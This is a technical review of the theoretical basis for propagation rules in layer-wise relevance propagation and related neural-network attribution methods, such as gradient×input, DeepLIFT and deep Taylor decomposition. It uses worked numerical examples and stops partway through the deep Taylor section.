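# The theoretical basis of propagation rules in layer-wise relevance propagation and related attribution methods

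## Attribution by backward propagation, and what it would mean to justify it

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of attribution methods, which explain an individual output of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is the score of a class such as "horse"; colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap. LRP computes the scores by passing a quantity called relevance backward through the network, from output to input. At each neuron, a formula called the propagation rule divides the neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Researchers designed these rules largely by hand, and how far theory supports them is still in dispute.

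*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows what people want from an attribution. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One is a deep neural network, and the other is a Fisher-vector model, an older design that classifies images from statistics of small patches. Both were very accurate on horses. On a horse photograph, the network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector model's horse score dropped sharply, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer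 changed from "car" to "horse".

The cutting and pasting makes this convincing, because the heatmap supplied a hypothesis about the model and changing the image confirmed it. But people can miss a problem when they inspect heatmaps. The neural network also relied on a spurious cue, since it partly recognised aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the image borders. The researchers had looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only after an algorithm sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

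### ReLU networks, the gradient and gradient×input

Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a network works in layers. Neuron $j$ takes the activations $a_i$ of the layer below, weights them, adds a constant $b_j$ called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$z_j=\sum_i a_i w_{ij}+b_j,\qquad a_j=\max(0,z_j).$$

The activations of the lowest layer are the input $x$. The top layer usually has no rectification, and $f(x)$ denotes the single class score to be explained.

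The gradient of $f$ lists, for each input feature, how fast the output changes as that feature changes. In a ReLU network it has a simple form, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write as a product of matrices. With $W_l$ for the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $L$ layers in all,

$$\nabla f(x)=W_1^\top M_1\,W_2^\top M_2\cdots W_{L-1}^\top M_{L-1}\,W_L^\top v.$$

The vector $v$ selects the class being explained. Each mask $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active on this input and a 0 for every inactive one. The input affects the gradient only through the masks, so the gradient stays the same as long as no neuron switches on or off. A connected set of inputs that share one gradient is called a linear region.

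A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons illustrates this. Let $h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, $h_2=\max(0,2x_2-x_1)$ and $f=2h_1+5h_2$. At $x=(3,1)$, the hidden activations are $h_1=2$ and $h_2=0$, the output is 4, and the gradient is $(2,-2)$.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into an attribution for image classifiers by scoring each pixel by the size of its derivative. In a linear model the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel, and close to a given image a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. One backward pass computes the whole map. The maps carry real information about where objects are: Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects and reached a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network that had never seen a box in training.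 (The winner, which had, reached 29.9%.)

Multiplying each derivative by the input value gives a second attribution, gradient×input:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input went to zero. In the small network the scores are $6$ and $-2$, which sum to the output, 4. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ multiplies every activation by $t$ and leaves the masks unchanged, so $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$. The function is therefore linear along the line from the origin to $x$, and Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that the scores sum exactly to $f(x)$, a property called completeness. With biases, the sum generally differs from the output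 by the biases' contribution.

Multiplying by the pixel value means that a pixel with value zero always scores zero. If black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give this example in *SmoothGrad* and add that such maps may look crisper because of edges in the photograph itself.

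### Why researchers looked beyond the gradient

People often complained that gradient maps looked noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image for no visible reason. Smilkov and colleagues traced the noise to the gradient itself. They followed a short path between two images that a person could not tell apart. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel varied widely.

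The small network shows how this can happen. If $x_1$ stays at 3 and $x_2$ rises past 1.5, the second hidden neuron switches on. The output is continuous at that point, with value 3, but the gradient jumps from $(2,-2)$ to $(-3,8)$, and gradient×input jumps from $(6,-3)$ to $(-9,12)$. Both gradient×input pairs sum to 3, so completeness does not prevent the jump. An image classifier has many neurons that can switch on or off in this way.

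Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how the effect grows with depth in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They took plain ReLU networks with random weights and assumed that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer, and that a quarter are active for both of two typical inputs. Only half of the neurons active for one input are therefore also active for the other. The share of common paths halves with every layer, so the correlation between the two gradients falls as $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. At 24 layers the correlation is about one in seventeen million, and the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise.

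This result is narrower than its later use suggests, as it applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. Shattering is also much weaker in residual networks, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. With the usual normalisation, their gradient correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. The evidence for trained networks is more an illustration. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a standard image classifier without skip connections. The gradient for "barbell" changed much faster from frame to frame than the prediction did.

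Another objection was conceptual, since a gradient describes how the output would vary around the present input. In the example of Montavon and colleagues, it shows what would make an image more or less a car, when the user asked what makes it a car. The problem is also clear for an inactive neuron, whose gradient is zero even though, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, its inactivity can carry information that the output depends on.

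None of this shows that a less noisy heatmap is more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and said that one cannot tell in advance whether they are. If they are, a method that removes the noise also removes part of the explanation.

### The idea of relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to explain why $f(x)$ differs from zero, the value at which their classifier is undecided. They argued that the derivative at $x$ does not explain this because it has no direct relation to the value of $f$ there. Their procedure assigns the whole output score to the output neuron as its relevance, divides that relevance among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats the division layer by layer down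 to the pixels.

In symbols, let $R_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$ and $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ the share that it passes down to neuron $i$. Two equations define the scheme:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The left-hand equation makes each neuron hand on exactly what it received. The right-hand equation makes a neuron's relevance the sum of all the shares that reach it from above. Adding up over a whole layer gives

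$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_i\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_j R_j,$$

so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$. This is conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a junction must flow out. In practice biases, and small constants that prevent division by zero, absorb some of the relevance, so many implementations conserve the total only approximately.

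A propagation rule is a formula for the shares $R_{i\leftarrow j}$, which the two equations do not determine. In the small network at $x=(3,1)$, the first hidden neuron produces the whole output and so receives all 4 units of relevance. Passing $6$ and $-2$ to the inputs satisfies both equations, and so does passing $4$ and $0$. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP as "a set of constraints" and said that a decomposition which meets the conservation equation need be neither unique nor meaningful. The rules they used make the shares proportional to the weighted activations $a_iw_{ij}$, and they leave open in their closing discussion whether that choice "can be analytically justified".

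### Tests, and three kinds of justification

Researchers can check an image classifier's answers against labels, but they can't check a heatmap this way because nobody knows the correct scores. A heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to its correctness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces images strikingly similar to the output of some attribution methods. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, two of which dominate the debate about LRP.

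The randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the attributions before and after. If the attributions hardly change, the method does not depend on what the model has learned and is not useful for tasks such as debugging.

The perturbation test destroys the regions of an image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. A faster fall in the output counts in the heatmap's favour. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) measures how fast the output falls by the area between the original prediction and the falling curve. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test from black-and-white digits to colour photographs.

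Test results are evidence about the particular models and images tested. A theoretical foundation should apply more generally, but the term can mean three different things, and a rule can have one without the others.

The first is a derivation, which starts with a quantity defined independently of the rule and shows that the rule computes or approximates it. For example, gradient×input can be derived as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting a feature to zero. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by one of the groups that introduced the method, also claims a derivation for LRP when it says that the method has a justification rooted in Taylor decomposition. This derivation is known as deep Taylor decomposition. A derivation justifies a rule only to the extent that its assumptions hold in real networks. It also doesn't show that the quantity is worth computing.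 Critics of the gradient, for instance, accept what it computes but object that it is the wrong quantity to use.

A uniqueness proof starts with requirements that any acceptable attribution should meet and shows that exactly one rule meets them all. Conservation is a natural requirement to include, but it is far too weak to single out a rule by itself. The proof gives no reason to accept the rule to a reader who rejects any of the requirements.

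Most users want a guarantee that connects the scores to what the model would do if something changed. For example, the guarantee might be that altering a feature with score zero leaves the output unchanged, or that removing a feature with a high positive score lowers it. Neither a derivation nor completeness provides such a guarantee. In the small network at $(3,1)$, gradient×input gives the first input a score of $+6$, which suggests that the output depends heavily on that input and would fall without it. But setting that input to zero raises the output from 4 to 10, because the second neuron, which was inactive, becomes active. The first-order estimate was correct within its linear region, but the change moved the input outside that region.

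The two tests look for this last kind of justification but do not establish it. Failing the randomization test damages the case for a method, but passing it proves little. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task's data distribution. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, fails Adebayo and colleagues' version of the test but passes one that uses images with several objects.

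### Uses beyond heatmaps

These distinctions matter more in practice than they did in 2015, when LRP mostly produced pictures for people to inspect. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists current uses of attributions. Researchers use them to find and correct spurious behaviour in vision models, and to steer a language model's output towards its instructions or evidence. They also use them to locate working parts of language models, including circuits (small sets of components that carry out a task together) and particular attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text). Some of these heads retrieve facts from the prompt, and others draw on what the model memorised in training.

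In such work, researchers use attributions to choose which component to study or edit, often without looking at a heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* concludes that the known weaknesses of attribution methods, such as insensitivity to a model's parameters, could now cause any procedure built on them to fail. It still describes the backward methods, including LRP's rules, as "a zoo of recipes".

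## The propagation rules and why conservation does not settle them

Most propagation rules compute the shares $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ by assigning a number to each input of neuron $j$, dividing it by the total of those numbers, and multiplying by $R_j$. The rules differ in the number they assign. The obvious choice is the contribution $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$, which neuron $i$ adds to the sum $z_j$ in the forward pass. Below, a superscript $+$ or $-$ keeps the positive or negative part of a quantity and sets the rest to zero, except that $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of neuron $j$'s positive and negative contributions.

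One neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, and no bias is enough to compare the rules. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the output is 1, and the neuron has one unit of relevance to pass down.

### Rules for the hidden layers

The basic rule, LRP-0, makes the shares proportional to the contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

The neuron in the worked example passes relevance of 3 and −2 to its inputs. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total $z_j$ receives relevance of the opposite sign to $R_j$. The bias keeps the fraction $b_j/z_j$, so a positive bias absorbs relevance, and a negative bias makes the inputs receive more than $R_j$ in total. The shares also have no upper limit. If the second input were 2.9 instead of 2, the contributions would almost cancel, and the same unit of relevance would split into 30 and −29.

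Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP-0, offered two remedies for this. One is LRP-ε, which moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.25$ the scores are 2.4 and −1.6, and ε absorbs the remaining 0.2. Each share is the LRP-0 share multiplied by $|z_j|/(|z_j|+\varepsilon)$, a factor close to 1 for neurons with a large total and close to 0 for neurons with a small one. Besides preventing division by zero, a large ε therefore reduces the relevance passed on by neurons with small totals. When Bach and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 100 on an ImageNet classifier, the heatmaps became coarser and showed less negative relevance. They suggested that a small total often means that large contributions have cancelled, and that such neurons produce much of the negative relevance, but they had checked this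 on only a few images. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the absorption as a benefit because it removes relevance from neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory.

The other remedy, the αβ-rule, loses no relevance to a stabiliser. It divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

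Bach and colleagues wrote the condition as $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta=-1$ is $\beta=1$ here. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the worked neuron passes down 2 and −1. The negative shares always total half the size of the positive ones, however strong the negative contributions are. Bach and colleagues thought such a cap reasonable for ReLUs, which fire only when their total input is positive. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, favoured the same setting because it produced "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and worked for many networks.

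If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the αβ-rule is 0/0. With α = 2, a program that replaces this fraction with zero passes down $2R_j$ instead of $R_j$. Papers also treat the bias differently. Bach and colleagues add its positive or negative part to the matching denominator, where it absorbs relevance, while the 2016 formula leaves it out and so conserves the total exactly. If α − β differs from 1, every layer multiplies the total by α − β. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) classes such settings as constant-sum rules, which one can still normalise afterwards.

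Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the z⁺-rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j.$$

The neuron in the worked example passes down 1 and 0. Negative contributions receive nothing, so if the output score is positive, every score in the network is zero or positive. The denominator also can't be zero in an active neuron without a positive bias, because the positive contributions add up to at least the neuron's output. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives this rule from a Taylor expansion for layers whose inputs are never negative, but leaves the bias out of the denominator.

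The γ-rule lies between LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule. It comes from a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon, Binder and others, and increases the positive weights by a factor of $1+\gamma$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j}+\gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j.$$

With $\gamma=1$ the contributions become 6 and −2, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Negative contributions still affect the scores, but less. For an active neuron without a bias, the denominator is $z_j+\gamma z_j^+$, which keeps the positive shares below $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times $R_j$, or twice $R_j$ when $\gamma=1$. In the version that Samek and colleagues give, the bias is an extra input with activation 1, and a positive bias is boosted like a positive weight.

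They favour positive contributions for a practical reason. They argue that one can hardly identify the separate positive or negative effect of each pixel in a stack of many convolutional layers, so it is better to assign relevance to groups of pixels. That is a reason for wanting a smoother map, but it doesn't show that the negative contributions played no part in the output.

### Rules for the input layer

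The z⁺-rule and the γ-rule assume that a neuron's inputs are not negative. ReLU activations meet this condition, but pixel values often do not, since many networks receive pixels shifted to an average of zero. For this case Montavon and colleagues proposed two further rules. The w²-rule is for inputs that can take any real value:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'}w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j.$$

In the worked example, the neuron passes a relevance of 0.5 to each input. The formula does not include the input values, so the second input receives half of the relevance even though it lowered the output. It would receive the same amount if its value were zero, provided that $R_j$ stayed the same.

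The bounded-input rule, which the literature writes as $z^{\mathcal B}$, is for pixels with a known lowest value $l_i\le 0$ and highest value $h_i\ge 0$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(z_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j.$$

The numerator is easier to read in the form $(a_i-l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (h_i-a_i)\,|w_{ij}^-|$. It measures how much more the pixel contributes to the neuron than it would at its least favourable value. If the inputs of the example neuron range from 0 to 4, the first is 3 above its least favourable value and the second is 2 below its own, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If the range is 0 to 10, the scores are 0.27 and 0.73. The second input now receives most of the relevance, although the activations, weights and output have not changed.

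Neither rule includes the bias in the denominator, so both conserve relevance exactly. Their denominators cause little trouble because the w² denominator is zero only if all the weights are, and the bounded-input denominator is zero only if every pixel with a nonzero weight is at its least favourable value. Montavon and colleagues tried both rules on a small network for detecting a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. Both rules produced blurred heatmaps, but the bounded-input heatmaps were well aligned with the digits, while the w² heatmaps were slightly misaligned.

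### One equation for many unknowns

| Rule | First input (contributes 3) | Second input (contributes −2) | Sum | Bias in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | yes |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | depends on the paper |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | yes |
| z⁺-rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | depends on the paper |
| Bounded-input rule, range 0 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | no |
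| w²-rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no |

All the rules except LRP-ε conserve this neuron's relevance, but they differ on whether the second input counted for or against the output. Any other pair of shares that adds up to 1 would also conserve it. Conservation gives one equation per neuron, but each neuron has as many unknown shares as it has inputs. The digit network of Montavon and colleagues had 1,568 pixels and 400 hidden neurons, so its lowest layer alone had 400 equations for 627,200 shares.

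Absurd rules can also satisfy the equations. Montavon and colleagues mention two: spreading the output evenly over all pixels, and assigning all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues gave a subtler example, in which a linear classifier's output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. On the worked neuron this gives 0.6 and 0.4. They objected that every feature then takes the sign of the prediction, which is unrealistic for many classification problems. But the z⁺-rule also gives no input a score of the opposite sign, and later that year Montavon and colleagues (including several of the same people) formally required that no score be negative. They acknowledged that this amounts to assuming a model without contradictory evidence. So the developers of LRP had not settled on what counts as an acceptable division.

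Bach and colleagues presented conservation only as a constraint and left the choice of rule to "the appreciation of the user". They justified making their own shares proportional to the contributions on grounds of plausibility. They argued that neuron $i$ sends $a_iw_{ij}$ upward during classification, and the backward pass should reflect that. In a linear network the contributions add up to the output, so the decomposition is immediate. For ReLU and tanh neurons, whose output rises with their input and is zero at zero, they judged that the contributions were still a sensible measure. They also suggested a further constraint, that the larger of two positive contributions should not receive the smaller share when the neuron's total and relevance are both positive. LRP-0, the αβ-rule and the γ-rule all meet this constraint, so it can't be used to choose between them. The later w²-rule can violate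 it. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 1 and 2, the contributions are 3 and 2, but the shares are 0.2 and 0.8.

LRP-0 also had experimental support. When Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels with the highest LRP-0 scores in images of handwritten digits, the classifier's score for the correct class fell quickly. It fell much more slowly when they inverted pixels with LRP-0 scores near zero. This is evidence that LRP-0 carries information about the classifier, but it gives little reason to prefer LRP-0 to other rules that conserve relevance, because the experiment did not compare them.

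Conservation leaves the choice of rule just as open where a network multiplies two signals instead of adding them. Long short-term memory networks, an older design for text and other sequences, do this when a gate (a number between 0 and 1) scales a signal. Samek and colleagues list three published rules for dividing the product's relevance, all of which conserve it: the signal receives all of it, the gate and signal receive shares in proportion to their values, or each receives half. The first rule performed best in experiments on standard networks of this kind, so the choice again rested on measured results.

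In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), Nyiri and Gibaru complain that users have to adjust γ, ε, α and β, or mix the rules, to suit each dataset. A guide for geoscientists, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), calls the rule for each layer "a design choice that should be justified".

### What LRP-0 computes

One of the rules does have a clear meaning. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives exactly gradient×input, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed by cancelling the activations. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron is its activation times the derivative of the output, $R_j=a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. An active neuron has $z_j=a_j$, and an inactive one has no relevance to pass on. The relevance one layer down is therefore

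$$R_i=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=a_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}}w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=a_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

The statement holds at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the derivative is 1, and the last step is to apply the chain rule layer by layer to extend it to the pixels. It also holds through max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several activations, because LRP and the gradient both send everything to that activation. Shrikumar and colleagues add that gradient×input avoids the numerical problem for which Bach and colleagues introduced ε, because the small activation in the denominator cancels before any division by it.

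On the networks that most people were explaining, LRP's basic rule was equivalent to multiplying the derivative by the input, although LRP was originally meant to replace the derivative.

With biases, the cancellation still works if the denominator includes the bias, because $z_j$ then still equals $a_j$, but the inputs' relevances no longer add up to the output. Suppose the neuron in the worked example has a bias of 1, so that its output is 2. LRP-0 and gradient×input both give 3 and −2, and the remaining 1 is assigned to the bias. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives 6 and −4, which add up to the output but no longer equal gradient×input. Bach and colleagues suggested redistributing the bias's share to the inputs, which would give 3.5 and −1.5 if it were divided equally. In general, when there are biases, the inputs' relevances cannot both equal gradient×input and add up exactly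 to the output.

The equivalence also depends on the activation function, because LRP-0 uses the ratio $a_j/z_j$ where the gradient uses the function's derivative. The two are equal for a ReLU, but for a tanh neuron with $z_j=2$ the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07, so LRP-0 passes down far more than the gradient would. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) confirm that LRP-0 equals gradient×input on networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, and report that it does not on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

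### What the other rules gain and lose

In ReLU networks, then, LRP-0 has the meaning that gradient×input has, a first-order estimate of the effect of setting a feature to zero. It also has the same weaknesses, including the noise. The other rules depart from it by changing the backward pass. Under the z⁺-rule, for example, relevance is still the activation times a coefficient, $R_i=a_ic_i$, but the coefficients follow

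$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}^+\,\frac{a_j}{z_j^+}\,c_j.$$

This rule drops the negative weights and replaces the ReLU's derivative with a ratio that lies between 0 and 1 when there are no positive biases. For the worked neuron, the ratio is 1/3. On a single neuron without a bias, LRP-0 is an αβ-rule with $\alpha=z_j^+/z_j$, which here gives $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$. This value of $\alpha$ depends on the neuron and the input, whereas the usual αβ-rule uses one constant for the whole layer.

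The departures make the scores more stable. In the small network of the previous section, the gradient×input scores jumped when the second neuron switched on at $x=(3,1.5)$. The z⁺ scores are $(3,0)$ at that point and $(2.8,1)$ at $x=(3,1.6)$. They change gradually because a neuron that has only just switched on has little relevance to pass down, and the z⁺-rule does not divide that relevance by the neuron's equally small activation. In Gibaru and Nyiri's test on VGG-16, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the maps of the other rules they tested by 0.06% to 0.11%.

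The loss shows in a network where one input has no effect. Let

$$f=\max(0,x+y)-\max(0,x),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are never negative, like brightness values. The output is then always $y$, whatever $x$ is. At $x=y=1$ the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 1. LRP-0 gives 0 to $x$ and 1 to $y$. The z⁺-rule gives all the relevance to the first hidden neuron, since the second contributes negatively, and then divides it equally between $x$ and $y$. So $x$ scores 0.5, and the scores still add up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general point: LRP satisfies conservation by construction, but under some rules an input that the function does not depend on can receive relevance.

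A stable map may still be more useful than a noisy one. But when a rule's scores differ from gradient×input, they need another explanation of what they measure.

### Related backward methods

Several other methods also alter the backward pass, and two of them do it with very little machinery. Let $g_j$ be the signal that arrives from above at neuron $j$, and $\hat g_j$ what remains of it after the ReLU. The signal one layer down is $g_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\hat g_j$ in each case, and the methods differ only in $\hat g_j$:

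- Gradient: $\hat g_j=g_j$ if neuron $j$ is active, and 0 otherwise.
- Deconvolution (Zeiler and Fergus): $\hat g_j=\max(0,g_j)$, whether or not the neuron is active.
- Guided backpropagation (Springenberg and colleagues): $\hat g_j=\max(0,g_j)$ if neuron $j$ is active, and 0 otherwise.

Deconvolution applies a ReLU to the backward signal instead of the forward ReLU's mask, and guided backpropagation applies both. Neither method satisfies conservation. In the network where $x$ has no effect, the signals at the two hidden neurons are 1 and −1. The gradient for $x$ is their sum, 0. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard the −1, so $x$ and $y$ each score 1. Montavon and colleagues remark that deconvolution gives its pixel values no defined meaning and aims only for a pattern people can interpret.

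Excitation backpropagation, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2016, treats the normalised positive contributions to a neuron as the probabilities of stepping from that neuron to each of its inputs. It then computes the probability that a random walk from the output reaches each neuron or input. This gives the same formula as the z⁺-rule. The two methods coincide when activations are not negative and, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) specifies, LRP uses the z⁺-rule in every layer.

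DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as an improvement on gradient×input, explains a difference. The user chooses a reference input, such as an all-black image, and runs it through the network. Each neuron then has a difference $\Delta a$ between its activation on the actual input and on the reference. A coefficient called a multiplier links these differences. For a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight, and for an activation function it is the slope between the two points:

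$$m_{ij}=w_{ij},\qquad m_j=\frac{\Delta a_j}{\Delta z_j}.$$

Multipliers chain together like derivatives, and an input's score is its total multiplier times its difference from the reference. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x^0)$, where $x^0$ is the reference. Biases do not break this equality because they cancel in the subtraction. DeepLIFT can also pass scores through a neuron that has switched off. In one example from the paper, two inputs switch off a ReLU, lowering the output from 0.5 to 0.1. Both gradients are zero, but DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 between the inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. However, every score depends on the reference. In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero reduces to LRP-0.

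A 2017 version of DeepLIFT follows positive and negative differences separately. In a weighted sum they mix:

$$\Delta z_j^+=\sum_i\left(w_{ij}^+\Delta a_i^+ + w_{ij}^-\Delta a_i^-\right),\qquad \Delta z_j^-=\sum_i\left(w_{ij}^+\Delta a_i^- + w_{ij}^-\Delta a_i^+\right).$$

An input that fell below its reference and has a negative weight raises the neuron, so it counts towards the positive part. At the activation function $g$, the positive part of the output difference is an average over two orders, with the positive change made before or after the negative one:

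$$\Delta a_j^+=\tfrac12\left[g(z_j^0+\Delta z_j^+)-g(z_j^0)\right]+\tfrac12\left[g(z_j^0+\Delta z_j^-+\Delta z_j^+)-g(z_j^0+\Delta z_j^-)\right].$$

The negative part has the same formula with the signs exchanged. For the worked neuron with a reference of zero, adding the positive contribution first raises the output by 3 and adding it second raises it by 1, so the first input scores the average, 2. The same calculation gives −1 for the second input. The αβ-rule with $\alpha=2$ gave the same scores by coincidence. If the second input is 1 instead of 2, the output is 2, and DeepLIFT gives 2.5 and −0.5 where the αβ-rule gives 4 and −2. These DeepLIFT scores average the effects of actual changes to the neuron's input, while the αβ-rule divides the output in a ratio that the user fixed in advance.

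## Deriving the rules by deep Taylor decomposition

In a 2015 paper, which a journal published in 2017, Montavon and colleagues called the earlier choice of rules "mainly heuristic". They proposed deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which derives rules from the Taylor expansion. The expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a sum with one term for each input. If those terms serve as the scores, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference point.

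### Expanding the whole network

The simplest version applies the expansion to the network's output in one step:

$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\sum_i\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i)+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

A root point is a reference point $\tilde x$ with $f(\tilde x)=0$. The term $f(\tilde x)$ then vanishes, so the scores add up to roughly the output if the higher-order terms are small. The idea comes from econometrics, where the Oaxaca method splits a difference between two groups, such as the gender wage gap, into contributions from several factors.

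Montavon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph $x$ of a building, a suitable root point $\tilde x$ is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference $x-\tilde x$ contains only the building, and multiplying it by the gradient at $\tilde x$ highlights the building pixels that raised the score. A good root point therefore removes the object and changes little else, which they formalise as the root nearest to $x$. They add that for a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root has the same direction as $x-\tilde x$, so no pixel receives negative relevance.

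But finding the nearest root takes an iterative search, which is slow for a large network and can fail because the problem is not convex. On their digit-detection network, Montavon and colleagues settled for the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value, and the scores still left out a large part of the relevance. Expanding around a point right next to $x$ avoids the search but leaves almost all of the output in $f(\tilde x)$, so the scores explain very little of it.

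The nearest root can also be an adversarial example, an input with changes too small for a person to notice that still greatly alter the network's output. Such a root would be unsuitable because it would still show the building. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022), which restates the derivation before criticising it, lists this problem among the developers' reasons for going further, along with the difficult search and the noisy gradient.

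A ReLU network without biases has one root that is easy to find, the origin. Shrinking the input towards zero keeps it in the same linear region, so the expansion is exact, but the expansion only gives gradient×input again. In the small network of the first section, the origin is the only root with non-negative inputs. Samek and colleagues object that this reference point is usually far from the actual image, and they blame the distance for spurious negative scores.

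### One expansion for each neuron

DTD divides the problem into many small ones. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations one layer below and expands each function around its own root point. Montavon and colleagues expected these functions to be much simpler than the whole network and their roots easier to find.

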